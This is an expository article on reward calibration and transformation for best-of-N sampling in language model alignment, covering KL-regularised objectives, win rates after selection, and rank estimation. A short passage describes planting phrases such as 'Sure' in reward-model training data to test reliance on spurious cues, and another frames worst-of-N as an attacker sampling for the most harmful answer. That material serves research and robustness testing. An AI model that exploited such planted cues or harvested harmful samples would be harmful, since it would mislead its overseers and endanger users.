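# Reward calibration and reward transformation for best-of-N selection in language model alignment

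## Why a model trained for one response can do badly when the best of N is kept

Reward calibration and reward transformation change the reward used to train a language model so that the training suits best-of-N sampling. In best-of-N sampling, a program draws N responses to the same prompt from the trained model, scores each one and returns the highest-scoring one. Ordinary training aims to improve the quality of a single response. *InfAlign* (Balashankar, Sun and colleagues, 2025) showed that this mismatch between training and use makes the ordinary objective suboptimal, and proposed calibration and transformation to correct it.

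Best-of-N is one of several methods that use extra computation at inference time to generate parallel samples. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, attribute the appeal of such methods to their simplicity and their ability to work on an existing model without more training. One trained model can therefore be used both with and without parallel sampling. For instance, in its GPT-5.5 system card, OpenAI (2026) described GPT-5.5 Pro as the same underlying model in a setting that uses parallel computation at test time.

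### Training with a KL penalty

For any prompt x, a language model assigns a probability to every possible response y. In reinforcement learning, this distribution is called a policy and written π(y|x). Training on human preferences usually starts from a model already fine-tuned on examples of good responses. This starting model is the reference policy, π_ref.

To get a score to improve, the developers collect pairs of responses to the same prompt, ask people or another AI system which is better, and fit a reward model to the answers. The reward model assigns a number r(x, y) to each response y to a prompt x. As Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024) explain in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, the fit normally assumes the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that an annotator prefers y₁ to y₀ is σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₀)), with σ(z) = 1/(1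 + e^(−z)). Under this model, a response whose reward is one point higher than the other's has a 73% chance of being preferred, and a response whose reward is two points higher has an 88% chance.

Reinforcement learning next adjusts the policy to raise the expected reward, minus a penalty for moving away from the reference policy:

maximise over π: E[r(x, y)] − β·KL(π ‖ π_ref), with y drawn from π

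The KL divergence is the average of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) over responses from the trained policy, measured in nats because the logarithm is natural. A smaller penalty weight β lets the policy move further from the reference policy. Developers want a small divergence because it implies that the policy largely keeps the reference policy's capabilities, as Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) note in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*.

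This problem has an exact solution. Fix the prompt, add a multiplier λ for the constraint that probabilities sum to one, and set the derivative with respect to π(y) to zero. The result, which *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives in an appendix, is r(y) − β·(log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) + 1) + λ = 0. Solving for π(y) gives

π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x)·exp(r(x, y)/β)

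The optimal policy is the reference policy with each response reweighted by the exponential of its reward divided by β. If one response scores a point higher than another, training with β = 0.5 multiplies the odds in its favor by e², about 7.4. With β = 2 the factor is about 1.6, and as β grows without limit the policy approaches the reference policy. There are too many possible responses to compute the optimal policy by listing them all. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, as one approximate way to reach it.

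The formula depends on the size of the gaps between scores. Doubling every reward changes the optimal policy exactly as halving β would. But best-of-N selects the same response after any rescaling that keeps the scores in the same order.

### Best-of-N and the standard win rate

The usual measure of a trained policy, the standard win rate, also ignores the size of the gaps between rewards. It is the probability that one response from the trained policy outscores one response from the reference policy to the same prompt, with a tie counted as half a win. A policy identical to the reference therefore scores 50%. Gui and colleagues prefer this measure to average reward because preference data show which response is better but do not determine the scale of the reward. Sriraman and Block make a similar case, and add that it is unclear whether a true numerical reward exists when all the evidence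 comes from comparisons.

A response's calibrated reward, u, is the share of the reference policy's responses to the same prompt that it outscores. The response beats a single draw from the reference policy with probability u, so the standard win rate is the average of u over the trained policy's responses. How u is spread around that average does not affect the win rate.

If scores vary continuously and never tie, the rank u of a response drawn from the reference policy is uniform between 0 and 1. The best of N independent draws ranks below u only if all N do, which has probability u^N, so the density of the selected response's rank is the derivative, N·u^(N−1). For N = 4, this density is 4 at the top and 0.5 at the median, so selection makes responses near the top about four times as likely and those near the median about half as likely. The selected response beats a fresh draw from the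 reference policy with probability N/(N+1), or 80% for N = 4, because each of the N + 1 responses is equally likely to score highest.

The same density shows how far best-of-N moves from the policy it samples. The KL divergence is the average of log(N·u^(N−1)) over selected responses, that is, log N + (N−1)·E[log u]. Under this density the average of log u is −1/N, so

KL(best-of-N ‖ sampled policy) = log N − (N−1)/N

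That is 0.64 nats for N = 4 and 3.6 nats for N = 100. Drift therefore grows slowly with the number of samples.

Beirami and colleagues proved that the formula is in general only an upper bound on the divergence, although researchers often quoted it as if it held for every model. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. At most, best-of-N returns the better output every time, so the divergence never exceeds log 2, about 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as N increases. At N = 4 the true value is 0.46 nats. For long text the discrepancy is usually tiny. If no response has a probability above δ, the formula overestimates the divergence by at most 2N(N−1)δ, which is under 0.003 nats when N = 4 and no response is likelier than one in ten thousand.

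Best-of-N and penalised training can even produce the same distribution. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (Balasundaram and Rameshwar, 2026) works through a uniform example with a logarithmic reward. In the notation used here, a reward of log u with β = 1/(N−1) turns the closed-form solution into the reference policy times u^(N−1), which is the best-of-N distribution. But training a policy and then keeping the best of N samples applies a second reweighting, which acts on the trained policy's own spread of responses. If training has removed that spread, the N responses are too alike for selection to help.

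### Two policies that change places

Suppose we compare two policies with the same reference policy. Policy A answers every prompt at about the 70th percentile of the reference policy's responses. Policy B answers at the 99th percentile 30% of the time and matches the reference policy the other 70%.

With one sample from each side, A wins 70% of comparisons. B wins 99% of the time with the 30% of its answers that are excellent and 50% of the time with the other 70%, which are ordinary, so its overall win rate is 0.3 × 0.99 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.647, or about 65%. Anyone choosing by standard win rate would pick A.

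When we draw four samples from each policy and keep the best, A gains nothing, because its four responses are all at the 70th percentile. The reference policy improves a good deal. A now wins only if all four reference responses fall below the 70th percentile, which has probability 0.7⁴ ≈ 0.24, down from 0.7 with one sample each.

B has at least one excellent answer among its four samples with probability 1 − 0.7⁴ = 0.76. Such an answer beats the best of four reference responses with probability 0.99⁴ = 0.96. In the remaining 24% of cases all four of B's responses are ordinary, and the contest is even. Together that gives 0.76 × 0.96 + 0.24 × 0.5, about 85%. (An ordinary draw can occasionally land above the 99th percentile, but this adds less than a tenth of a percentage point.)

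The reversal has already happened at N = 2, and it does not last for ever:

| Samples drawn from each side | A beats the reference | B beats the reference |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 65% |
| 2 | 49% | 74% |
| 4 | 24% | 85% |
| 16 | 0.3% | 86% |
| 100 | under 0.1% | 52% |

B's advantage fades at large N because the reference policy then nearly always produces at least one response above the 99th percentile. B can match that only with its ordinary draws, and it has 70% as many of those as the reference policy. As N grows, B's win rate approaches 0.7/1.7, or about 41%. The right policy therefore depends on N as well as on whether selection is used, and a training reward designed for best-of-4 may work poorly for best-of-1000.

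B also doesn't need to drift further from the reference policy than A to get its result. If A's answers are spread evenly from the 69th to the 71st percentile, its KL divergence from the reference policy is log 50, or 3.9 nats. If B's excellent answers are spread evenly over the top two percentiles, its divergence is about 0.6 nats.

Policy A is an exaggerated example. The closed-form solution gives more weight to a response the higher it scores, so exact training on any increasing reward would raise the chance of a 99th-percentile answer at least as much as that of a 70th-percentile one. The exact solution can still have a milder problem, which is that it uses its limited divergence on improvements across the whole range when only the top will count. Training would have to be imperfect to produce a policy closer to A. *Compute Aligned Training* (2026) argues that objectives built on the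 average encourage a model to collapse onto one mode, usually a "safe" and generic response, whereas an objective built for best-of-N does not penalise N − 1 failures so long as one sample succeeds.

### How often the reversal occurs

The clearest measurements come from mathematics, where a program can check the answer. Researchers report pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct, which equals the success rate of best-of-k with a perfect checker. *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why* (Yang, 2026) compares models trained by reinforcement learning with their base models on the same problems. It counts a reversal only when the data support both an early lead for the trained model and a later loss. On 1,060 competition problems, two trained models with 1.5 billion parameters met this standard, leading on one attempt and falling behind somewhere between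 roughly 10 and 60 attempts. For two 7-billion-parameter models, the data did not support a loss at up to 128 attempts.

Yang also trained models from a single 1.5-billion-parameter base and tested them on 3,000 new problems, with up to 4,096 attempts at each. All four runs with GRPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, fell behind the base model at around 200 attempts and did not catch up. Supervised fine-tuning outperformed the base model throughout.

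In the public models, the losses came from a small group of problems. Reinforcement learning helped with hard problems on average, but on 2–3% of the problems that the base model could sometimes solve, the trained model kept giving the same wrong answer. This is a more severe version of what happens with policy A. A model that solves a problem in 1% of attempts has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. If training lowers that rate to 0.01%, the chance falls to 2.5%, but a score based on single attempts barely changes.

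Some earlier reports of reversals rest on weaker evidence than it appears. Yang re-examined nine public models under the shorter length limits common in published work. Only one met the standard for a reversal, and only narrowly, even before correcting for the number of models tested. Base models tend to write longer solutions, so they hit the length limit more often, which can create a reversal or hide one.

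The order of training stages also matters. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), reinforcement learning after supervised fine-tuning kept raising pass@1 while pass@32 fell, but reinforcement learning applied directly to the pre-trained model raised both. *KARL* (2026), a study of agents that search for information, reports gains at every number of attempts. After three rounds of training, the best of two attempts outscored the best of sixteen from the base model. Training for one response therefore does not always hurt selection from many, but nothing in the objective prevents this harm, since the objective does not refer to N.

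Balashankar and colleagues make the training objective depend on N by changing only the reward. They first calibrate the reward by replacing each raw score with u, the response's rank among the reference policy's responses to the same prompt. They then transform u with a function Φ that suits the selection rule. For best-of-N, Φ rewards the highest ranks far more than the middle ones. Finally, they run ordinary KL-regularised reinforcement learning with Φ(u) as the reward.

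## Setting the objective: a win rate measured after selection

Before reshaping a reward, developers have to decide what the trained policy should achieve. They need to specify how to select the response, what it must beat, which scores decide the winner, and which distribution the KL penalty applies to. Each choice changes the reward that training should use.

### The win rate after selection

A selection rule is a procedure that picks one response from several samples. Balashankar and colleagues represent it as a map T between distributions. The input is the policy's distribution over responses to a prompt, π, and the output, T(π), is the distribution of the response that the user finally receives. For best-of-N with no tied scores,

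T(π)(y) = N·π(y)·c(y)^(N−1)

where c(y) is the share of the policy's own responses that y outscores. This share changes during training because the policy changes, whereas the calibrated reward u always refers to the reference policy.

Plain sampling is the map that leaves π unchanged. Worst-of-N, which returns the lowest-scored of N samples, can represent an attacker who asks N times and keeps the most harmful answer. Chow, Tennenholtz and colleagues (2024), in *Inference-Aware Fine-Tuning for Best-of-N Sampling in Large Language Models*, use an equivalent definition and note that it also covers search and self-correction.

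The inference-time win rate, W(π), is the standard win rate with T(π) in place of the trained policy and T(π_ref) in place of the reference policy. Let v(y) be the probability that a response y beats a selected response from the reference policy. Then W(π) is the average of v over the trained policy's selected responses. Under best-of-N, y must outscore all N independent reference responses to beat the selected one, so v = u^N, where u is the probability that y outscores a single reference response.

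The InfAlign objective subtracts the usual penalty from this win rate:

maximise over π: W(π) − β·KL(π ‖ π_ref)

With plain sampling, this is the objective of IPO, an earlier method of training on preferences. β also limits how far the optimal policy can drift from the reference policy. The reference policy scores 0.5 with no divergence, and a win rate cannot exceed 1, so the optimal policy's divergence is at most 0.5/β, or 5 nats for β = 0.1.

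In this objective, the same reward model selects the response and determines which response wins. Balashankar and colleagues keep this simplification in their theory but use a separate judge in their experiments. Chow and colleagues separate the two roles from the start, using one score to select a response and another as its reward.

### Some reward always works

Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises expected reward, the sum of each response's probability times its reward. The inference-time win rate doesn't have this form, because the value of a good sample depends on how good the other N − 1 are likely to be. Even so, Lemma 1 of the InfAlign paper shows that for any reference policy, reward model, selection rule and β, there is a reward R such that ordinary KL-regularised training on R has an optimum that also solves the inference-time objective.

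The proof takes one line. Let π* be a solution, and set

R(y) = β·log(π*(y)/π_ref(y))

With this R, the closed-form solution π_ref·exp(R/β) equals π*. (The ratio causes no trouble, because π* cannot use a response that the reference policy never produces. Its KL divergence would be infinite.)

So in principle, developers lose nothing by changing only the reward in the training procedure. But the lemma gives no way to find that reward, since computing R requires π*, the policy that training is supposed to find. The proof doesn't use any property of best-of-N or win rates, so the same argument shows that almost any policy, including a bad one, is optimal for some reward.

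### The coupled equations

Theorem 1 says more about what R must be. The same derivation as for the ordinary problem, with α as the multiplier, now gives

∂W/∂π(y) − β·(log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) + 1) + α = 0

The derivative of the win rate now stands where the reward stood before. The optimal policy and its reward must therefore satisfy two equations together:

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)·exp(R(y)/β)

R(y) = ∂W/∂π(y), evaluated at π = π*

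The reward R(y) of a response y is the rate at which the win rate rises as the policy gives y more probability. It equals the sum over all responses z of v(z)·∂T(π)(z)/∂π(y), because making y more likely also changes how often every other response is selected. Plain sampling doesn't have this effect, so R(y) is the calibrated reward u.

An example with only two possible responses, one good and one bad, shows how the equations work. Suppose the reference policy gives the good response 10% of the time and the trained policy gives it with probability p. Best-of-4 returns the good response with probability 1 − (1−p)⁴, which is 34% for the reference policy. Counting ties as half, the win rate is one half plus half the difference between the two policies' success rates. Its derivative, 2(1−p)³, is the reward of the good response relative to the bad one. With β = 0.1, the coupled equations become

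log(p/(1−p)) = log(0.1/0.9) + 20(1−p)³

and the solution is p ≈ 0.52. Optimising the same objective for a single sample gives p ≈ 0.94. If we then apply best-of-4 to both, the policy trained for one sample wins 83% of comparisons and the policy trained for best-of-4 wins 80%, but their divergences are 2.0 and 0.55 nats. Once the policy gives the good response about half the time, four samples nearly always include it, and pushing p higher uses up divergence for little gain.

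One could try to solve these equations by alternating between computing R from the current policy and computing the optimal policy for that R. Even the first step is infeasible for a real language model, because computing each R(y) requires a sum over all possible responses, and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^470 responses of 100 tokens. Balashankar and colleagues add that it is unclear whether the alternation would reach the optimum.

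The two-response example shows that it can fail. If we start at the reference policy, the reward for the good response is so large that p jumps from 0.1 to more than 0.9999. An extra good sample is then worth almost nothing, so the next reward is close to zero, p falls back to 0.1, and the cycle repeats forever.

Smaller steps fix this for best-of-N. In *Inference-Aware Meta-Alignment of LLMs via Non-Linear GRPO*, Takakura, Wachi and colleagues (2026) proved that the expected reward after best-of-N selection is concave in the policy, so adding a KL penalty gives exactly one optimum. Their algorithm converges to that optimum by adding a second KL penalty for moving away from the current policy at each step. With a weight of 1 on this second penalty, p in the example goes from 0.10 to 0.29, 0.41 and 0.46, and settles at 0.52. The algorithm also avoids the impossible sum by estimating the reward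 from a small group of samples, eight per prompt in their experiments.

The convergence proof doesn't extend to worst-of-N, where the objective is not concave. In the example, worst-of-4 returns the good response only if all four samples are good, and the equations have more than one solution. The objective is 0.50 at one solution, p ≈ 0.10, which is barely above the reference policy, and 0.77 at another, p ≈ 1. The alternation starts at the reference policy and stops at the poor solution, because improving one sample in four hardly helps while the others are still bad. Satisfying Theorem 1 is therefore necessary for an optimum but does not guarantee one.

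Balashankar and colleagues avoid the sum differently, by working with ranks instead of individual responses, which lets them derive explicit transforms.

### Where the KL penalty applies

The InfAlign objective penalises the divergence of the policy itself from the reference policy, KL(π ‖ π_ref), although users see only selected responses. Balashankar and colleagues defend this with the example of jailbreaking. An attacker may draw N responses and keep the least safe one, but the same model must stay suitable for people who use it for other tasks and with other procedures.

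The alternative is to penalise KL(T(π) ‖ T(π_ref)), the divergence between the two distributions of selected responses. The InfAlign paper notes that a change of variables then reduces the problem to ordinary alignment. With ρ = T(π), the objective is the average of v under ρ minus β·KL(ρ ‖ T(π_ref)), which is the standard problem with T(π_ref) as the reference policy and v as the reward. Its solution is T(π_ref)·exp(v/β), normalised. The last step is to find the policy π that produces this distribution after selection.

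That last step is easy for best-of-N. In the two-response example, the closed form raises the success rate after selection from 34% to 98.7%, leaving a failure rate of 1.3%. A policy fails after selection only if all four samples fail, so its failure rate on one sample is the fourth root of 1.3%, or 34%, and its success rate on one sample, p, is 0.66.

This version is easier to solve, but it puts little pressure on the samples that selection discards. Take N = 16 and β = 0.1, and compare a policy that always answers from the top tenth of the reference policy's range with one that does so half the time and otherwise answers from the worst thousandth:

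| Policy | Win rate after best-of-16 | Objective, penalty on the policy | Objective, penalty on selected responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Always from the top tenth | 91% | 0.68 | 0.77 |
| Half from the top tenth, half from the worst thousandth | 84% | 0.45 | 0.75 |

Writing rubbish half the time lowers the objective by 0.01 if the penalty applies to the selected responses, and by 0.24 if it applies to the policy. In the second case, the policy scores lower than it would with no training.

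This objection is weak for a model that is always served with best-of-16. Its users almost never see the bad samples, so the main loss is wasted computation. Users also experience the divergence after selection, so that seems the more natural divergence to penalise. But always serving the model this way is a demanding condition, because N must stay fixed and selection must stay on for every kind of prompt, even when switching it off would save money. OpenAI, for example, already offers GPT-5.5 both with and without parallel computation.

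Even a model that met the condition would have to answer prompts unlike those in training, and drift on the training prompts may worsen those answers. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter model on mathematics, science questions and tool use, then tested it on unrelated benchmarks. The KL divergence on the new task predicted how much ability the model lost elsewhere, with a quadratic fit explaining 71% of the variance. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) reports a weaker relationship, with a correlation of 0.52 across its models, methods and datasets, and finds that a larger divergence did not always mean more forgetting. Neither result is a direct test of the penalty, and Shenfeld and colleagues, for instance, ran their reinforcement learning without one.

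This evidence also differs from the objective in the direction of the KL divergence. Both studies measure KL(π_ref ‖ π), which averages over the reference policy's responses, while the objective penalises KL(π ‖ π_ref), which averages over the trained policy's. The two are nearly equal for small changes to the policy but not for large ones. For example, the best-of-4 distribution is 0.64 nats from its reference by the objective's measure and 1.6 nats by the studies' measure, which is more sensitive to responses that the policy has nearly stopped giving.

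The same reversal affects a theorem in the InfAlign paper's appendix. It states that, for log-linear models, the KL penalty is equivalent to continuing supervised fine-tuning alongside reinforcement learning. The proof uses the formula for KL(π_ref ‖ π), so the exact equivalence holds for that divergence, not the one in the objective. For a model with several uses, the case for penalising the policy is still stronger, but it rests more on the practical argument than on the theorem.

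### The choice of opponent

A win rate compares a model's responses with those from another distribution. Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, proved that the only evaluations that respect both the preferences in comparison data and how often a model gives each response are forms of win rate against some chosen distribution. That distribution can be fixed, or it can be a second model trained at the same time. InfAlign fixes it as the reference policy with the same selection rule, so under best-of-N the trained model and the reference policy each draw N samples.

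This choice lets us measure how much training adds when we are going to draw N samples anyway. A comparison with a single reference sample mixes the benefit of training with the benefit of selection. Without any training, best-of-32 sampling from the reference policy already beats a single sample from that policy 97% of the time. This rate is N/(N+1), which Beirami and colleagues proved to be the most that an untrained policy can reach. Training could then add only about three percentage points, however much it improved the responses.

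The opponent also changes which policy looks better. A selected response at rank u beats a single reference sample with probability u and the best of N reference samples with probability u^N, so the win rate against the stronger opponent depends more on responses at the very top of the range. Suppose one policy always answers at the 90th percentile, and another answers at the 99th percentile 30% of the time and at the median otherwise. After best-of-4 selection, the first policy beats a single reference sample 90% of the time and the second 87%. Against the best of four reference samples, the first wins 66% of the time and the second 74%.

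These differences matter because optimising under a KL penalty requires choosing where to improve. Zhang and Ranganath showed that under the Bradley–Terry model with no penalty, the same policy maximises the win rate against every opponent.

Errors in the reward model may also do more harm against a stronger opponent. Sriraman and Block extend their guarantee for best-of-N to any opponent that gives each response at most L times its probability under the reference policy, and the term for reward-model error in their bound grows in proportion to L. L is 1 for a single reference sample and N for the best of N reference samples, because selection makes the top response up to N times as likely. The actual loss may be much smaller than this upper bound.

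Chow and colleagues maximise the expected reward of the selected response without comparing it with an opponent's, so the scale of the rewards affects training. If scores range from 0 to 10 on one prompt and from 0 to 1 on another, training will give more weight to the first, even if people care equally about both. The objective also has no KL term. Balashankar and colleagues object that its optimum is degenerate, because the policy can abandon all but the top-scoring responses without penalty, and call it unsuitable where a model must keep its other abilities.

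For tasks with a right answer, though, the choice between expected reward and win rate hardly matters. As in the two-response example, the win rate is one half plus half the difference in success rates, and training cannot change the opponent's success rate. Maximising the win rate is therefore the same as maximising the chance that at least one of N attempts is correct, apart from a factor of two in the effective penalty strength.

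## Calibrating the reward against the reference policy

Computing a response's calibrated reward, u, exactly would require every response the reference policy could give to the prompt, so developers estimate u from a sample. The estimate is least reliable for responses that beat nearly everything in the sample, which are the ones best-of-N tends to select.

### Definition

The formulas so far have assumed that scores never tie. To cover ties, Balashankar and colleagues count each one as half a win, as in the standard win rate:

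u(x, y) = P(r(x, z) < r(x, y)) + ½·P(r(x, z) = r(x, y)), with z drawn from π_ref

If 94% of the reference policy's responses score lower than y, 2% score the same and 4% score higher, then u = 0.95.

In statistics, a forecaster is usually called calibrated if it rains on 70% of the days for which she gives a 70% chance of rain. The calibrated reward is also a probability, but it describes the reward model's ranking rather than what people prefer. If a response scores 0.1 higher than everything the reference policy produces, its calibrated reward is 1, yet under the Bradley–Terry model annotators would prefer it only 52% of the time. A reward model can therefore predict human choices perfectly and still be miscalibrated in the InfAlign sense, which means only that its raw scores differ from the ranks.

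### Properties

Calibration preserves the order of responses to a prompt. If y scores at least as high as y′, it does at least as well as y′ against every reference response, so its average result is at least as good. Two responses with different scores can still have the same calibrated score if the reference policy never produces a score between theirs.

Calibration also gives the same result after any strictly increasing transformation of the raw scores. If m is a strictly increasing function, m(r(y)) exceeds m(r(z)) exactly when r(y) exceeds r(z), so every comparison stays the same. The function can differ from prompt to prompt. Two reward models that order responses identically therefore give identical calibrated rewards, even if one scores from 0 to 1 and the other from −50 to 50.

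When scores are continuous, u is uniformly distributed under the reference policy. To prove this, for any a between 0 and 1, let s be the score that exceeds a fraction a of the reference policy's responses. A response has u ≤ a exactly when it scores s or less, which by the choice of s has probability a under the reference policy.

Because of this uniformity, exact training on Φ(u) gives the trained policy's ranks a density proportional to exp(Φ(u)/β), regardless of the prompt, the reward model or the reference policy. For example, training on u itself with β = 0.1 gives a win rate of 90% and a divergence of 1.3 nats on every prompt.

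Raw scores don't have this property. Suppose the reference policy's scores on a prompt follow a normal distribution with standard deviation s. Exact training on them raises the average score by s²/β, at a divergence of s²/(2β²). With β = 1, a prompt with s = 0.5 has a win rate of 64% at a divergence of 0.125 nats, while a prompt with s = 2 has a win rate of 92% at 2 nats. The divergence is 16 times as large on the second prompt only because the reward model happens to spread its scores more widely there.

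Real reward models do vary in this way. Balashankar and colleagues trained one on Anthropic's helpfulness data, scored 100 reference responses to each of 10 random test prompts, and plotted the scores against the ranks. On most prompts the points lay well away from the line where score equals rank, by amounts that differed between prompts. This variation matters more than the gap itself, because Bradley–Terry training isn't designed to put scores on that line, and a single rescaling would fix every prompt if they all followed the same curve. The test covered only ten prompts and one reward model, so it can't show how common the problem is.

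Uniformity also makes the closed-form solution easier to use. Turning π_ref·exp(r/β) into probabilities requires dividing it by its sum over all responses. Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025), in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, calculate that for normally distributed scores with a standard deviation of 1 and β = 0.1, estimating this sum would take more than 10^40 samples per prompt. With the calibrated reward, the sum is β(e^(1/β) − 1) for every prompt. Their method, QRPO, uses this value to fit the policy to its target by regression.

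### A test with planted phrases

Balashankar and colleagues also tested whether calibration makes a reward model less reliant on misleading cues. They added "Sure" to the start of the preferred responses in the helpfulness training data, and "Sorry, I can't help you with that" to the preferred responses in the harmlessness training data. In the test data, they added the phrases to the rejected responses instead, so a model that had learned to reward the phrases would choose wrongly. The calibrated reward models were more accurate on this test data than the uncalibrated ones.

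This result is hard to attribute to ranking, because the test compares the scores of two responses to the same prompt, and calibration cannot reverse their order. At most, ranking against a finite sample turns some wrong choices into ties. The InfAlign paper mentions training separate calibrated reward models, so the improvement may come from that extra training. If a reward model overrates a response because of a planted phrase, the response also gets a high rank.

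Ranking limits how much a response can gain from an extreme score. A response that scores ten standard deviations above the average gets a calibrated reward of at most 1, barely more than a response at the 99th percentile.

### What ranking discards

The calibrated reward ignores the size of the differences between scores. If three responses score 1, 2 and 10, replacing the 10 with a 3 doesn't change their calibrated rewards, provided the reference policy never produces a response that scores between 3 and 10. Calibration also removes differences in spread between prompts. Responses to a question with one short correct answer may get nearly identical scores, while responses to a request for medical advice may range from excellent to dangerous and get very different scores. After calibration, the rewards for both prompts are spread evenly from 0 to 1.

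Losing the size of the gaps between scores doesn't matter if the goal is a high win rate, which doesn't depend on gap size. It matters when the raw score has a meaningful unit, such as the share of software tests that a program passes, or when mistakes do much more harm on some prompts than on others. The lowest-ranked response may only be dull on one prompt and may help someone build a weapon on another, but both get a calibrated reward near 0.

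Ranking can also magnify noise. If all the responses to a prompt are about equally good, their order depends mostly on the reward model's errors, yet the calibrated reward still separates the first from the last by a full point. With raw scores, such a prompt would have little influence on training.

Calibration also removes differences in difficulty between prompts. Matrenok, Menet and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training*, derived the optimal policy for maximising the average of the highest raw score among k samples. This policy puts more pressure on prompts where the reference policy rarely does well. In their illustration with k = 4, a given raw score earns a larger training reward on a hard prompt, where reference scores average 0.2, than on an easy one, where they average 0.8. When they replaced raw scores with ranks, the optimal training reward depended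 only on the rank, k and β, not on the prompt's difficulty. The advantage is that the solution is explicit, whereas with raw scores developers have to solve for it numerically on each prompt.

### Estimating the rank

Before reinforcement learning starts, a program draws K responses to each training prompt from the reference policy, scores them with the reward model and stores the sorted scores. During training, the reward model scores each new response as usual, and the program looks up its place in the stored list:

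û = (stored scores below r(x, y) + ½·stored scores equal to r(x, y))/K

Balashankar and colleagues use K = 100. The stored responses have to come from the reference policy's full distribution, or û will estimate a rank in a different one. For QRPO, Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre sample at temperature 1 without cutting off unlikely words. In their early experiments, more conservative sampling gave less varied scores, and the trained model performed worse.

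Balashankar and colleagues estimate that calibration with K = 100 takes about 29% of total training time. A simple count of compute gives the same figure. If one forward pass through the model takes one unit of compute, calibration takes 100 units per prompt. A training pass takes about three units, one for the forward pass and two for backpropagation, and their training ran for the equivalent of 80 epochs, or 240 units. Calibration therefore uses 100 of the 340 units. This count doesn't measure running time, and it leaves out the responses that reinforcement learning has to generate.

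Calibration's share of the total depends heavily on the length of training. With 10 epochs instead of 80, it would be 77%. But developers can reuse the stored scores as long as the prompts, the reference policy and the reward model stay the same. If they train nine policies with different values of β for 80 epochs each, calibration accounts for about 4% of the total.

### The size of the error

A standard result in statistics, the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, limits the largest error over all possible responses to a prompt. With probability at least 1 − δ, that error is no more than

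√(log(2/δ)/(2K))

For K = 100 and 95% confidence, this is √(3.69/200), or about 0.136. Halving it requires four times as many samples.

The typical error for a single response is much smaller than the general bound. Each stored score falls below the response's score with probability u, so the standard error of û is √(u(1−u)/K). With K = 100, this is 0.05 at the median, 0.022 at u = 0.95 and 0.01 at u = 0.99. The general bound is larger because it covers every rank at once, including the middle of the range, where the estimate is noisiest.

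These errors stretch or compress the gaps between responses to the same prompt but never reverse their order, because a higher score always exceeds at least as many stored scores as a lower one. The program uses the same stored scores throughout training, so more training on a prompt does not average out its errors.

A steep transform magnifies the errors in û. For best-of-4, Balashankar and colleagues use Φ(u) = e^(10u), which equals about 13,400 at u = 0.95. If û is one standard error too high, the reward rises to 16,600 (24% too high), and if û is one standard error too low, it falls to 10,700 (20% too low). An error of 0.136 changes the reward by a factor of 3.9. At u = 0.95, only an underestimate can be this large, because û cannot exceed 1, so an overestimate raises the reward by a factor of at most 1.65.

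The optimal policy then takes the exponential of the reward. Suppose we divide Φ by e^10, so that rewards run from almost 0 to 1, and train with β = 0.1. At u = 0.95, overestimating u by one standard error multiplies the response's weight in the optimal policy by 4.4, and underestimating it by the same amount divides the weight by 3.3. If we train on u itself with the same β, the factor is only 1.24 in either direction. In practice, part of the error cancels when the probabilities are rescaled to sum to one, because responses with similar ranks have similar errors.

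### How many reference scores are enough

Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre got good results with far fewer than 100 reference scores per prompt. Their best QRPO models used one on Magpie-Air and three on UltraFeedback, both chat datasets, and 20 on LeetCode programming problems. With a single reference score, û can only be 0 or 1.

They also varied the number of reference scores while training an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on Magpie-Air. In what they call the off-policy setting, where the reference policy generated the training responses, the trained model's average reward rose steadily with more scores. When they used the dataset's responses, which a stronger model had written, one or three scores worked almost as well as more. They explain that the stronger model's responses mostly lie in the sparse upper tail of the reference scores, where extra samples add little precision.

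The number of reference scores needed also depends on the penalty strength β. In exact training on u, a response gains probability only if its rank is above a threshold, which is 0.77 for β = 0.1 and 0.98 for β = 0.003. A handful of reference scores can roughly identify the top quarter of responses but not the top 2%. This fits their results. With β = 0.003, the off-policy model needed many reference scores to come close to the model trained on the dataset's responses, but with β = 0.1 it did better than that model even with relatively few. They trained only one model per setting, though, so their error bars show variation between repeated evaluations, not between training runs.

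A few reference scores can be enough because û is correct on average. With one reference score, a response at rank 0.95 gets a reward of 1 on 95% of draws and 0 on the rest. QRPO uses û directly as the reward, so these errors tend to cancel over many prompts.

They don't cancel after a curved transform. With one reference score, Φ(û) can only be Φ(0) or Φ(1), and its average is (1−u)·Φ(0) + u·Φ(1), which is a straight line in u. In other words, however steep the chosen transform is, the average training reward is linear in the rank. With more scores, the average moves closer to the intended curve. For Φ(u) = e^(10u), the number of "wins" among K stored scores has a binomial distribution, which gives an average reward of (1 − u + u·e^(10/K))^K:

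| Reference scores per prompt | Average reward at the median | Average reward at the 95th percentile | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11,014 | 20,925 | 1.9 |
| 3 | 3,059 | 18,992 | 6.2 |
| 20 | 275 | 14,803 | 54 |
| 100 | 168 | 13,671 | 81 |
| Exact ranks | 148 | 13,360 | 90 |

QRPO's success with one to three scores doesn't carry over to training for best-of-N. With three scores, the 95th-percentile response gets only about six times the reward of the median one, instead of 90 times. With 100 scores, the reward keeps most of its intended shape.

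### Saturation at the top

A response that beats all K stored scores gets û = 1, however good it is. With K = 100, a response at the 99th percentile does this 37% of the time (0.99^100), and one at the 99.9th percentile does it 90% of the time. When this happens, the response gets the same reward as even better ones. In the closed-form solution, responses with equal rewards keep the relative probabilities they had under the reference policy.

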